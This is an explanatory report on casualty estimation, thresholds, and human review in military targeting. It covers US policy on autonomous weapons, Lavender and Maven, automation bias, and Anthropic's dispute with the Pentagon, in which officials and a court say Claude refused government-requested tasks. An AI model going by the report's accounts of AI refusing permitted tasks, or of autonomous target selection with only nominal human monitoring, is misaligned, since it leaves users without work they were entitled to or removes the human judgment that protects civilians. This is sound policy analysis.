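The population figures can also be poor. Marc Garlasco, who worked on US targeting for the 2003 invasion of Iraq, told Defense Daily that his team used historical census data. He also said that the Pentagon had not compared its predictions with actual deaths in more than 20 years. A Pentagon spokesman said that too many things affect civilian casualties to isolate the effect of one estimation tool. Larry Lewis of CNA strongly disagreed, saying that statistics on a tool's effectiveness were practical and necessary because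 he and his colleagues had seen differences between predicted and actual harm. The spokesman's point is a reasonable objection to crediting a tool with saving lives, but it is still possible to check whether strikes with an estimate of zero killed no civilians.

The largest omission from the estimate is the chance that the target is misidentified. According to a footnote in the 2015 instruction, most collateral damage incidents result from misidentification. The New York Times found a much smaller share in its review of strikes in Iraq and Syria. The instruction gives no figures, so it is hard to tell whether the two disagree or cover different wars and kinds of incident.

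Suppose the military wants to bomb an isolated house that it believes contains six fighters. There are no other civilians nearby, so the casualty estimate is zero. If there is a probability *p* that the six people are actually civilians, and the bomb would kill everyone inside, then:

Expected civilian deaths = expected deaths among bystanders + (*p* × number of people at the target)

| Chance of misidentification (*p*) | Official estimate | Expected civilian deaths per strike | Expected civilian deaths in 100 such strikes |
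|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 0.06 | 6 |
| 5% | 0 | 0.3 | 30 |
| 10% | 0 | 0.6 | 60 |
| 20% | 0 | 1.2 | 120 |

A threshold can therefore stop the safer of two strikes. If the military is 99 percent sure of its target but expects to kill one bystander, the strike has 1.06 expected civilian deaths. A threshold of zero would send that decision to a higher authority, while the strike in the last row could go ahead with 1.2 expected civilian deaths.

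Civilians whom nobody has seen also raise the expected death toll. If one strike in ten kills a family of five hiding in a cellar, that adds another 0.5 expected deaths per strike, even though the official estimate is still zero.

In these examples, choosing a smaller bomb would help only if it spared some of the people in the house. Cutting the chance of misidentification from 10 to 5 percent would save 30 civilians in 100 strikes. There appears to be no reliable public figure for how often US forces misidentify their targets, so we can't say which row is closest to reality.

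### Who chooses the threshold?

The law of war forbids excessive harm to civilians but sets no numerical limit. A casualty threshold is a policy limit on the expected harm a commander may accept without asking someone more senior. It doesn't determine whether a strike is lawful, because that depends on how the expected harm compares with the target's military value.

US thresholds grew out of a failed attempt to kill the Taliban leader Mullah Omar on 7 October 2001, according to Peter Gersten, a retired Air Force officer who ran the Predator operations cell that day. He told Defense Daily that a drone crew had found Omar in Kandahar with four other people. Gersten was sure they were bodyguards, but a military lawyer in Florida said they might be civilians and refused to allow the strike. Omar drove away and the crew lost him. Gersten said US Central Command held a conference a few months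 later to set acceptable numbers in advance, mainly so that lawyers could not stop a commander in the same way.

The limit was 30 civilian casualties during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. For much of the Obama administration it was zero for most targets, but it could be far higher for a senior leader. Gersten gave the example of a limit of 30 for Osama bin Laden. The administration relaxed its rules at the end of 2016, and the Pentagon removed numerical limits from its doctrine in 2018 because, a spokesman said, it had not found them "effective or useful". The 2018 targeting doctrine could still require commanders to refer a strike to a higher authority.

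Even the old thresholds did not always delay a strike for long. In 2015 and 2016, Gersten sometimes woke General Lloyd Austin, then head of Central Command, to ask permission to risk 15 civilian casualties. Gersten said Austin told him each time to use his own judgement. When a strike was less urgent, discussion about a target could take hours.

People who have worked on these rules disagree about their value. Chris Woods, then director of the monitoring group Airwars, told Defense Daily that lower thresholds reduce civilian harm by making commanders think about the people on the ground. David Deptula, a retired Air Force general, argued that a threshold of zero goes far beyond what the law requires and gives an enemy such as the Islamic State more time to commit atrocities. Neither cited figures that would settle the question. Researchers would need to compare similar strikes under different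 thresholds to test Woods's claim, and would also need to estimate how much the strikes that commanders called off prolonged the war to test Deptula's.

Reported Israeli thresholds in Gaza were much higher than the US limit for low-ranking Islamic State fighters. In April 2024, +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language site Local Call quoted Israeli intelligence officers as saying that, early in the war, the army accepted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior Hamas member it attacked, and more than 100 for some senior commanders. The New York Times reported in December 2024 that an order of 7 October 2023 let mid-ranking officers approve strikes that endangered up to 20 civilians.

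| Force and period | Low-ranking fighters | Senior leaders |
|---|---|---|
| US, much of the Obama administration | Usually 0 | Up to 30 in Gersten's example |
| Israel, first weeks of the Gaza war, as reported | 15 to 20 | More than 100 in some cases |

The Israeli military disputed this account. It said it assesses the military advantage and expected harm of each strike individually and doesn't attack if the harm would be excessive. It acknowledged to The New York Times that it had changed its rules of engagement after 7 October but said its forces had consistently followed the law. The published numbers come largely from officers who spoke anonymously.

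Thresholds alone don't show which force harmed more civilians. A force with a threshold of 30 may rarely approach it, while one with a threshold of 15 may approach its limit hundreds of times a week. Neither set of numbers includes people misidentified as targets.

### The US civilian-harm programme

In 2022, the Pentagon set up the Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response programme to address some of these weaknesses. It placed advisers in regional commands and created a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence for training, data and research. According to ProPublica's *Top Commanders Told Hegseth Not to Cut Civilian Protection Program, Poll Showed* (2026), staff tried to show commanders what everyday life was like in a combat zone, and some acted as a "red team" that argued against proposed strikes. The Air Force inspector general had suggested a similar role after the Kabul strike.

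Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut most of the programme in 2025. He first asked senior commanders to choose between cutting 65 percent of the staff, keeping only a small office in Washington, or closing the programme. Nine commands chose the 65 percent cut, and the two responsible for nuclear weapons and cyber operations asked to keep everything. Central Command warned in a memo that cuts would increase the risk of misidentifying targets. The Army's civilian leadership called the programme redundant and wanted Congress to repeal the law behind it.

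The programme shrank from just under 200 people to about two dozen, some of them part-time. Central Command had said it needed at least nine of its 16 staff but was left with one. (Central Command started with ten, according to Truthout's *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI*, which summarises reporting by The Intercept.) The Center of Excellence went from 40 people to nine. The Pentagon also scrapped a records database and developed an AI assistant to speed up the remaining work, according to Turse's *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026).

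The savings were small by Pentagon standards. Officials told ProPublica that civilian-protection work across all the commands had cost about $80 million a year, roughly the price of six Reapers based on the figure RAND cited.

The Pentagon acknowledged that its operations killed 153 civilians in 2025, not counting strikes on boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific, according to CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026). On the first day of the 2026 Iran war, a US strike hit a school beside a naval base in the city of Minab and killed more than 100 children. The strike resulted from outdated intelligence, according to early reports on the military's investigation.

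We can't tell whether a fully staffed programme would have prevented the Minab strike. Its staff might have noticed that the intelligence was old, but US forces made similar mistakes both before the programme existed and while it was intact. The strike does show a limit of casualty estimation, because an accurate blast calculation would not have corrected a belief that the school was a military building.

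The programme may recover some of its staff. In April 2026, Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, proposed restarting it with 70 full-time people, about 35 percent of its former size. No decision appears to be public. ProPublica's *Empty Seat* reports that in September the US did not attend a meeting of the international group on civilian harm it had founded with the Netherlands, although a Pentagon spokesperson had said the department "remains committed" to its responsibilities. Congress could also press for a restart. Eleven Democratic senators wrote to Hegseth about the cuts in April, and their party takes control of the defence committees in January 2027, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026).

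### Which parts could software do?

Software already does much of the measuring and arithmetic. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2009) authorised two programs for this, and the military later adopted a more automated tool called the Digital Imagery Exploitation Engine. A computer can calculate a hazard area and compare dozens of weapons faster than an analyst, and is less likely to make an arithmetic mistake.

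Software could also look for signs that the information is wrong. The 2009 rules required images less than 90 days old, or less than 180 days old if nothing suggested that the area had changed, and a program can easily flag older ones. Targeting experts told Bloomberg that software could compare a target with public sources such as Google Maps and send anything odd to a person. This check might reveal a school that military records still list as part of a base, if the public map is right.

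Estimating how many people are in a building is harder. Garlasco was working with a university on ways to use mobile-phone data, which would be more current than an old census. But a neighbourhood average can be wrong for a single house. The officers who spoke to +972 said that if half of a Gaza neighbourhood seemed to have left, software counted a house that normally held ten people as holding five. A family usually stays or leaves together, though, so the house may hold ten people or none. If all ten are there, the estimate of five could fall below a threshold that the real number would exceed.

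US service members already use two AI tools, Maven Smart System and AskSage, to assess the civilian surroundings of operations, according to Truthout. The New Republic's *Hegseth Swapped Key Pentagon Office for AI Before Iran War* reports that a defence official called Maven a "better layer of protection" for civilians. There appears to be no public comparison of Maven's assessments with those of the staff who left, or with what happened after the strikes.

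Other parts of the method involve choices that more data can't settle. Someone has to decide how sure the military must be before it treats a person as a fighter, whether to assume the worst about a building of unknown purpose, and how many civilian deaths a particular target is worth. Experts interviewed in Lyngaas's *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* said that people should never hand this last decision to software.

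A casualty threshold isn't enough to make that decision, because it doesn't account for military advantage. A program can check that an estimate of 1.5 is within a policymaker's limit of two. But the casualty estimate for the mortar in the shed is the same whether its crew is about to fire on a crowded base or abandoned it a month ago. The military advantage of destroying it is much greater in the first case, so either a person must weigh that advantage at the time or whoever wrote the rule must have foreseen the difference.

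## Do law and policy require a person to approve each target?

Neither the law of war nor US policy explicitly requires a person to approve each target. The Pentagon requires weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment", and senior officials must approve many autonomous weapons before the armed forces can develop or use them. Pentagon officials say that people make every decision to strike, but this is current practice, which commanders could change without breaking any published rule. International talks have not produced a binding rule either.

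### What the law of war requires

The rules of distinction, proportionality and precautions apply to every attack, whatever the weapon. They determine what an attacker may hit and what the attacker must check first, but they don't mention human approval. As Lyngaas reported, the law holds commanders responsible for their targeting decisions without explicitly limiting where in the process they may use AI.

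The law can still forbid the use of an autonomous weapon in a particular place. Gary Corn, a lawyer who used to advise the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Lyngaas that a commander must be confident that the weapon will stay within the legal limits on targeting. If a drone recognises tanks reliably but often mistakes tractors for them, a commander might lawfully send it over uninhabited desert where an enemy tank column is moving, but might break the law by sending it over farmland at harvest time.

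Attackers must do everything feasible to verify their targets, and in some cases this duty could also require a human check. If the data link is working, an analyst is watching and the target isn't about to escape, a lawyer could argue that asking the analyst to check the target is a feasible precaution. If jamming has cut the link, nobody can make that check, and the commander must decide before launch whether the weapon is reliable enough without it. Any such duty would depend on the circumstances of the attack, so it would not be a general rule that a person must approve every target.

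### Directive 3000.09

The main US policy on these weapons is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Its central requirement is that weapons be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't define "appropriate". Officials can therefore argue that a commander exercises enough judgment by deciding where, when and against what to release a weapon, even if the weapon then picks the individual targets.

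The directive would not require anyone to approve each attack by the armed drone in the earlier example, which patrols a road and attacks any vehicle carrying a mortar. The drone would have to complete its attacks within the area and time that the commander intended. If it couldn't, it would have to break off or request more input from the operator. The operator would need training and a clear procedure for switching the drone off.

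The Pentagon's policy chief and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff would both have to approve a drone like this twice, before formal development begins and again before the armed forces use it. The Pentagon's research chief would also have to approve its development, and the acquisition chief its use.

Before development, the officials must confirm that the design accounts for the risk to people and things that aren't targets. They must also see a preliminary legal review and a plan for testing the weapon under realistic conditions, including an enemy's attempts to defeat it. Before the weapon goes into use, they check the test results, the operators' training and a completed legal review. The tests must have shown that engineers can quickly reprogram the weapon if it starts behaving in unintended ways.

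A substantial change to the software, the mission, the surroundings or the kind of target requires a new review. For example, approval for a drone that attacks warships would not cover a version that attacks trucks.

Four groups of weapons don't need the senior review. These examples show where the exemptions end:

| Weapon | Senior review? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A missile that follows a truck the operator has selected | No | It is semi-autonomous |
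| A ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles by itself while a sailor supervises | No | It defends a crewed ship and fires only at objects |
| A similar gun that protects an unmanned boat | No | It defends an unmanned vessel and fires only at objects |
| A device that automatically disables car engines with radio waves | No | It is non-lethal and acts only on equipment |
| A supervised gun that automatically fires at people approaching a base | Yes | It targets people |
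| The drone that patrols the farm road | Yes | It is autonomous and doesn't defend a base or vehicle |

The Pentagon accepts some weapons, such as the defensive guns, that fire without a person approving each target. The exemption for bases and crewed vehicles covers attacks that leave very little time to respond or involve too many incoming weapons for people to handle. A person must supervise the gun and be able to stop it, but doesn't have to trigger each shot.

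The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior review "in cases of urgent military need". The waiver doesn't remove the general requirement for human judgement. The directive doesn't cover mines or cyber weapons.

It is hard to tell how much the review has held back autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch (2023) cited a 2019 congressional report that identified no weapon that had gone through the review, which had existed since 2012. When campaigners asked in January 2023, a Pentagon official would not comment on individual weapons. The armed forces may have avoided designs that needed approval, relied on the exemptions, or carried out reviews in secret.

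The 2023 revision kept the basic approach. It added a flow chart and a working group to help officials decide which weapons need a review, but Breaking Defense reported that it imposed no major new limits on developing autonomous weapons.

Even a strict review approves a type of weapon, not individual attacks, and an approved weapon can still hit the wrong target. The directive requires developers to reduce unintended attacks "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", but gives no number for an acceptable level.

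### What changed in 2026

In April 2026, the US military revised its joint targeting doctrine without announcing it. Bloomberg obtained the document, which is unclassified but not public. A new chapter on the future of targeting describes a shift from systems where a human starts each action to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of war and adversaries' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

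This is a prediction and doesn't authorise any particular weapon, so the drone on the farm road would still need the senior review. The same document warns against relying too heavily on AI without human oversight, and calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" but doesn't supply them.

The revision still matters because the targeting doctrine describes the steps of a strike, including the commander's decision to approve it, whereas Directive 3000.09 mostly governs how the Pentagon designs, tests and buys weapons. If a later edition of the doctrine made the prediction a procedure, US forces could stop approving some targets individually without any change to the directive.

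The directive may change too. On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update it within 90 days and review it every year after that (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) thought the order could signal a major change in policy on autonomous warfare.

The deadline was 3 September. No updated directive appears to be public as of early December, so the 2023 version is the newest available. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or finished an update without publishing it.

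The memorandum gives only a rough idea of what an update would contain. It calls for faster adoption of AI that is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action when necessary. A weapon that a supervisor can stop would meet that definition, so an update could follow the memorandum and still let weapons choose their own targets.

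Congress may put some of the policy into law. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the annual defence bill on 10 June, five days after Trump signed the memorandum. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would write the existing review into law and spell out some of what human judgement requires. Autonomous weapons would need:

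- supervision by human operators, who receive enough data to monitor the weapon
- a way for people to intervene or end an attack
- a fail-safe that lets people take manual control
- records of the data and logic behind each choice of target

The draft would also set up a register of failures and near misses, and ban AI from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. But it doesn't require a person to approve each conventional target. The committee largely endorsed lethal autonomous weapons, urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, and proposed a command for robotic and autonomous systems. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon is planning an Autonomous Warfare Command, which Congress would have to authorise.

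A law would be harder to undo than the directive, which the Pentagon can rewrite alone. But the Senate text is not yet law. Lawmakers were still debating the defence bill in early December and could change or drop these sections. Enforcement would also depend on the Pentagon's testing office, which would have to check that the weapons work as expected in realistic conditions. The Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

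### "A human is always in the loop"

Pentagon officials describe current practice in much stronger terms than the directive uses. One told Bloomberg that the department ensures "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that its AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets". In spring 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senators, "We follow the law and humans make decisions."

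These statements can be true even though no rule requires human approval, because a commander can always be stricter than the directive. For example, the Pentagon may have approved a mode in which an air-defence battery fires by itself, but the commander may still order the crew to approve every shot because airliners are flying nearby. The rules of engagement for a whole war can contain the same restriction. In both cases, a person approves each target because of an order, which another order could reverse the same day.

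Another official went further and told Lyngaas that, under the 2023 directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop" when US forces use autonomous capabilities. If this means that a person starts each attack, the directive doesn't support it, because it permits autonomous weapons and exempts some of them from senior review.

The official may have meant only that a person switches the weapon on and takes responsibility for it. By that standard, the operator who sends the drone to patrol the farm road is also in the loop. The statement would then be accurate even if no one looked at the truck before the drone attacked it.

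Outsiders can't easily check what happens in practice. They would need to know, for each strike, who or what selected the target and whether a person approved that target or only the launch of the weapon. The records in the Senate draft would help investigators find this out if they could get access.

### Anthropic's contract limits

A supplier can try to set stricter limits than the law in a contract. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's AI model Claude for "all lawful uses", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. Anthropic objected to two uses, mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Since no US law bans autonomous weapons as such, "all lawful uses" could include them.

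The negotiations failed after several months. Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that in March 2026 Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, and that Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business.

Anthropic argued that AI is not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that people should make the final decision to use force. But the company did not refuse all work on targeting. According to Lyngaas's sources, Claude helped flag possible targets for commanders during the Iran war, a form of decision support.

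The Pentagon argued that Anthropic's restrictions could compromise military operations, for example if a model refused a task or shut down unexpectedly. It also objected to a company having any say in how the armed forces fight. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, said after a court victory that no private company would "insert their opinions in the chain of command".

If the Pentagon's AI really does not select or strike targets, Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons would have restricted little of what US forces were doing at the time. It would have mattered more if the Pentagon later changed its practice. Anthropic and the Pentagon could also have disagreed, perhaps in the middle of an operation, about whether a particular weapon was "fully autonomous". Such a disagreement could easily arise over a weapon like the one in the Zaporizhzhia petrol station strike, which people directed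 to the station before its software selected an object there.

Two courts reached different conclusions about the designations. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled for Anthropic, finding that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its views on AI safety. She struck down one designation and blocked both Trump's government-wide ban on Anthropic and Hegseth's order that military contractors stop doing business with it.

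On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic because the company refused a contract term the department considered essential, not because of its opinions. The judges noted that restrictions built into Claude had already stopped it from doing tasks government users requested. They also cited a dispute over whether the contract barred using Claude in an overseas operation. In their view, the Pentagon could reasonably worry that a defence system relying on Claude might "fail to engage".

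Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote in dissent that Congress passed the law to protect government systems from threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, not from an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its product. Judge Lin had similarly found no "articulable basis" for believing that Anthropic would sabotage its model, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

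The factual findings don't necessarily conflict. A model can refuse a task because of a restriction its maker has disclosed, which may be a real problem for a military user without being sabotage. The judges disagreed about whether the government may treat such a restriction as a security threat. Both rulings could stand because they concern different laws. Anthropic said it might ask the full appeals court to review the ruling against it. Neither case settled whether a person must approve each target.

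The June memorandum would make it harder for other companies to impose similar limits. It orders agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can disable an AI system the armed forces depend on or prevent its use. As far as the law permits, agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against this policy, although they can grant waivers for up to a year.

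### Britain reconsiders its rule

Britain has had a stricter policy than the United States but may relax it. In June 2026, British defence officials were considering dropping the requirement that humans always choose targets, according to Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026), which summarised a Financial Times report. One official said that "our adversaries won't care about having a human in the loop". Other NATO countries were debating similar changes.

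The official argues that a force that waits for a person to approve each attack may lose to an enemy whose weapons don't wait. But an enemy's use of such weapons wouldn't make Britain's any better at telling a soldier from a civilian, and the law of war would still apply to a British commander who used one. Britain doesn't appear to have made any decision public.

### The UN talks

A treaty could require a person to approve each target, but only for the countries that joined it. Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its 128 member countries make decisions by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement.

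A group of government experts worked on possible rules from 2024 to 2026. It adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript. The next month, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee supported a resolution calling for negotiations. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, then proposed that the convention's review conference in Geneva start them.

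The conference ended in the early hours of 21 November without agreeing to do so. Instead, members gave the expert group two more years to "elaborate" an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" because a binding treaty was still possible. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted countries to conclude one by the end of 2026.

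Campaigners saw the result as another delay, and the group Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate". Campaigners accused Russia and the United States of blocking stronger language, according to AP's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*. Both countries are leading developers of AI weapons and want more freedom to build them.

Because the new mandate doesn't require the experts to negotiate a treaty, they can spend two years on detailed rules and still produce only a voluntary declaration. Even a binding treaty wouldn't apply to a military power that declined to join.

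### What the Red Cross wants

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants a binding treaty, but it isn't asking for a person to approve every target. It set out this position in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), a response to the experts' draft report in August.

The draft already required human judgement and control. It would also ban any autonomous weapon whose effects its users can't anticipate and limit as the law of war requires. The Red Cross considered the draft a strong enough basis for negotiations but asked for two more rules.

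One proposed rule would ban autonomous weapons that target people. The Red Cross finds it hard to imagine using such weapons in a realistic battle without a significant risk of breaking the law. A soldier who is wounded or surrendering is no longer a lawful target, and a weapon would have to detect this from a raised hand or a dropped rifle. The Red Cross also fears that police forces, armed groups or criminals could acquire these weapons.

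The other rule would limit the remaining autonomous weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. A tank remains a military object even if the situation changes after launch. A civilian bus is a lawful target only while soldiers are using it, and it could be carrying schoolchildren again by the time the weapon finds it.

Together, these rules would require a person to select every human target, but a weapon could still choose among enemy tanks by itself. The drone on the farm road would probably be illegal. A mortar is a military object by nature, but an ordinary pickup truck is a lawful target only because it is carrying one, and the driver may have unloaded it an hour ago.

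The US directive is also stricter about autonomous weapons that target people than about those that target objects. Its exemptions for defensive weapons cover only those that fire at objects, so an autonomous weapon that targets people needs approval from senior Pentagon officials. The Red Cross wants to ban such weapons without exception.

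## What does human review achieve when software proposes the targets?

Human review can stop a mistaken strike when the reviewer has enough time and can draw on evidence that the software didn't use. In some cases from recent wars, one or both were missing. Israeli officers reportedly spent about 20 seconds reviewing some targets in Gaza. Before a US missile strike on an Iranian school in 2026, some staff expected their software to catch out-of-date intelligence. Failures of review are much better documented than successes, because there appear to be no public figures for how many bad proposals reviewers reject.

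### How many hours does checking take?

The time a force needs for review is easy to calculate:

Reviewer-hours = number of targets × minutes per target ÷ 60

The best-known case is Lavender, an Israeli software system. In April 2024, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that it had marked as many as 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants. One officer told them that he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that the person was a man, and handled dozens a day.

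| Time per person | Total reviewer-hours | Ten reviewers, eight hours a day | 100 reviewers, eight hours a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 206 | 2.6 days | About 2 hours |
| 5 minutes | 3,083 | 39 days | 4 days |
| 30 minutes | 18,500 | 231 days | 23 days |

Spending half an hour on each person on the list would therefore have taken 90 times as long as spending 20 seconds, but an army that could spare 100 qualified people for about a month could still have done it. The officer's account also suggests that a shortage of hours wasn't the whole problem, because checking even 90 targets a day at 20 seconds each takes only half an hour.

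The table shows the scale of the work, not what Israel did. The army didn't attack everyone on the list, the 20-second figure came from an anonymous officer, and other officers may have taken longer. A single check also isn't enough, because shortly before the strike someone must confirm where the person is and who is with him.

The Israeli military rejected the account. It said that it did not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was one, and that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It also said that analysts had to examine each target independently and verify that it met the legal definition. But a rule that analysts must check each target doesn't show how thoroughly they did so. Time-stamped records of each review, along with the number of targets rejected, would help settle the dispute.

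What reviewers check matters as much as how long they take. According to +972's sources, the army knew that Lavender was wrong in about 10 percent of cases. If that rate applied to the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. Checking that a target was male might reveal the error if a woman was using a militant's phone, but not if a male relative or neighbour was.

In an invented example, software proposes 1,000 targets, of which 100 are wrong. Of these errors, 60 come from out-of-date military records and 40 from the software misreading good information.

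| What the reviewer does | Out-of-date records caught | Software mistakes caught | Wrong targets left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 of 60 | 0 of 40 | 100 |
| Glances at the software's summary | 0 of 60 | 10 of 40 | 90 |
| Studies the same records carefully | 0 of 60 | 30 of 40 | 70 |
| Studies the records and new pictures of the site | 45 of 60 | 30 of 40 | 25 |

A careful reviewer who has only the old records will approve all 60 targets for which those records are wrong. More time helps with these targets only if the reviewer uses it to check other sources.

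### When do people defer to a machine?

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It could make a long review as weak as a short one, because a reviewer who already trusts the software may spend the extra time looking for reasons to agree.

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), participants in a simulated drone mission briefly saw a series of pictures marked as enemies or civilians. They then saw one of the pictures without its mark and had to say whether it showed an enemy or a civilian. A robot agreed or disagreed with them at random, and they could then change their answer. When the robot disagreed, they changed their answer in most cases, and their accuracy fell from about 70 percent to about 50 percent, the rate expected from guessing.

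The participants had to rely on a fading memory, which gave them a good reason to want advice. An analyst who can replay a video has less reason to defer to advice. The participants also had no chance to learn over weeks of work that the robot's advice was useless.

People sometimes make the opposite mistake and ignore a machine that is right. Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave 9,000 adults in nine countries an aircraft identification task, with advice from either a person or an AI. The people with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most likely to rely on it too much, and overreliance levelled off among those who knew the most. If soldiers behave the same way, a short introductory course on AI could make them worse reviewers than no course.

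Neither experiment tested a military targeting team, whose members have training, colleagues and responsibility for the result. The special operations analysts who gave up on Maven in Somalia had seen many of its mistakes and came to distrust it. Reviewers may therefore trust software more as it improves and its remaining mistakes become rarer and harder to spot.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that reviewers are deferring to the software. If the software is right 95 percent of the time, a perfect reviewer approves 95 percent of its proposals, only five percentage points fewer than a reviewer who approves everything without looking. To tell the two apart, a commander could secretly add some known mistakes to the list of proposed targets and count how many the reviewers reject.

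Lawyers and former officials have warned about the problem but have not measured it. In an analysis quoted in Futurism's *The Military's AI Fever Is Leading Into Disaster, Critics Say*, the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, argues that commanders may become "too willing to defer to algorithmic recommendations". In September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions that involve AI, according to Oliverio's *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026).

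### Somalia before and after Maven

Evidence from real strikes is harder to interpret than an experiment. Shabibi looked at what happened in Somalia after Maven arrived at the Baledogle airbase in December 2017. The monitoring group Airwars published his analysis jointly with the news site that ran it as The Intercept's *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026). The main figures also appear in Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026):

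| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

The increase in strikes accounts for 35 of the 54 additional civilian deaths. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The other 19 additional deaths reflect a higher rate.

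The change from one harmful strike in seven (roughly nine of 64) to one in five (about 31 of 153) is weak evidence that the underlying risk changed. If the risk had stayed the same, chance would produce a gap this large more than a quarter of the time.

The rules for strikes also changed shortly before Maven arrived. In 2017, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", which loosened the requirement that US forces have near certainty that the target was present and that they would not harm civilians. The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military relied more on private contractors. Any of these changes could have led to more strikes, more civilian deaths per strike, or both.

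Maven could have contributed too, since the military wanted it to find more targets and speed up attacks. It would have been unreliable in its first years. According to Manson's book, the first models were less than 30 percent accurate in unfamiliar terrain, and sometimes less than 10 percent. Those figures may not apply to Somalia, because the developers had trained the first models on thousands of hours of drone video from there. But if the analysts did stop using the software soon after it arrived, it can't explain much of a change that lasted two years.

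Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology is critical to protecting civilians in wartime. The Somalia figures don't support the claim that Maven made strikes safer, though they can't show that it increased civilian deaths either. To find out, researchers would need to compare strikes that used Maven with similar strikes that didn't, under the same rules and in the same period. That is almost impossible because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes involved AI.

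During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, a detection by Maven led to a mistaken strike. Most US surveillance was focused on his compound near the village of Barisha. Maven detected a vehicle about 300 metres away that the human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it.

One of the men inside, Barakat, later told NPR that he and two friends were on their way home from work at an olive press. The friends, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo, died. Barakat lost his right arm. The US military rejected his account and never released the results of a second review.

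The software correctly detected a vehicle, but a person still had to work out who was in it, and the military had sent most of its cameras elsewhere. Better detection gave the commander one more judgment to make during a raid. If Barakat's account is correct, two farm workers died as a direct result of the software detecting a vehicle that people had missed.

### A thousand targets in a day

The Iran war made this problem much larger. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours from 28 February 2026, which CSIS calls a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven Smart System. By 31 March the total had reached 11,000, according to Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran*. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule*, a July commentary in Foreign Policy In Focus, puts the total at 13,500 strikes, almost all of them supported by Maven.

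General Michael Kurilla, who led US Central Command until 2025, said his staff had built a system able to attack over 1,000 targets every 24 hours, "with the capacity to do even more". Lyngaas reported that the additional data also required more people to review and approve the targets.

Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, told Bloomberg that planning about 1,000 targets for the 2003 invasion of Iraq had taken 50 to 100 people six months. He said that in the Iran war, one person had done the equivalent work for twice as many targets in two weeks.

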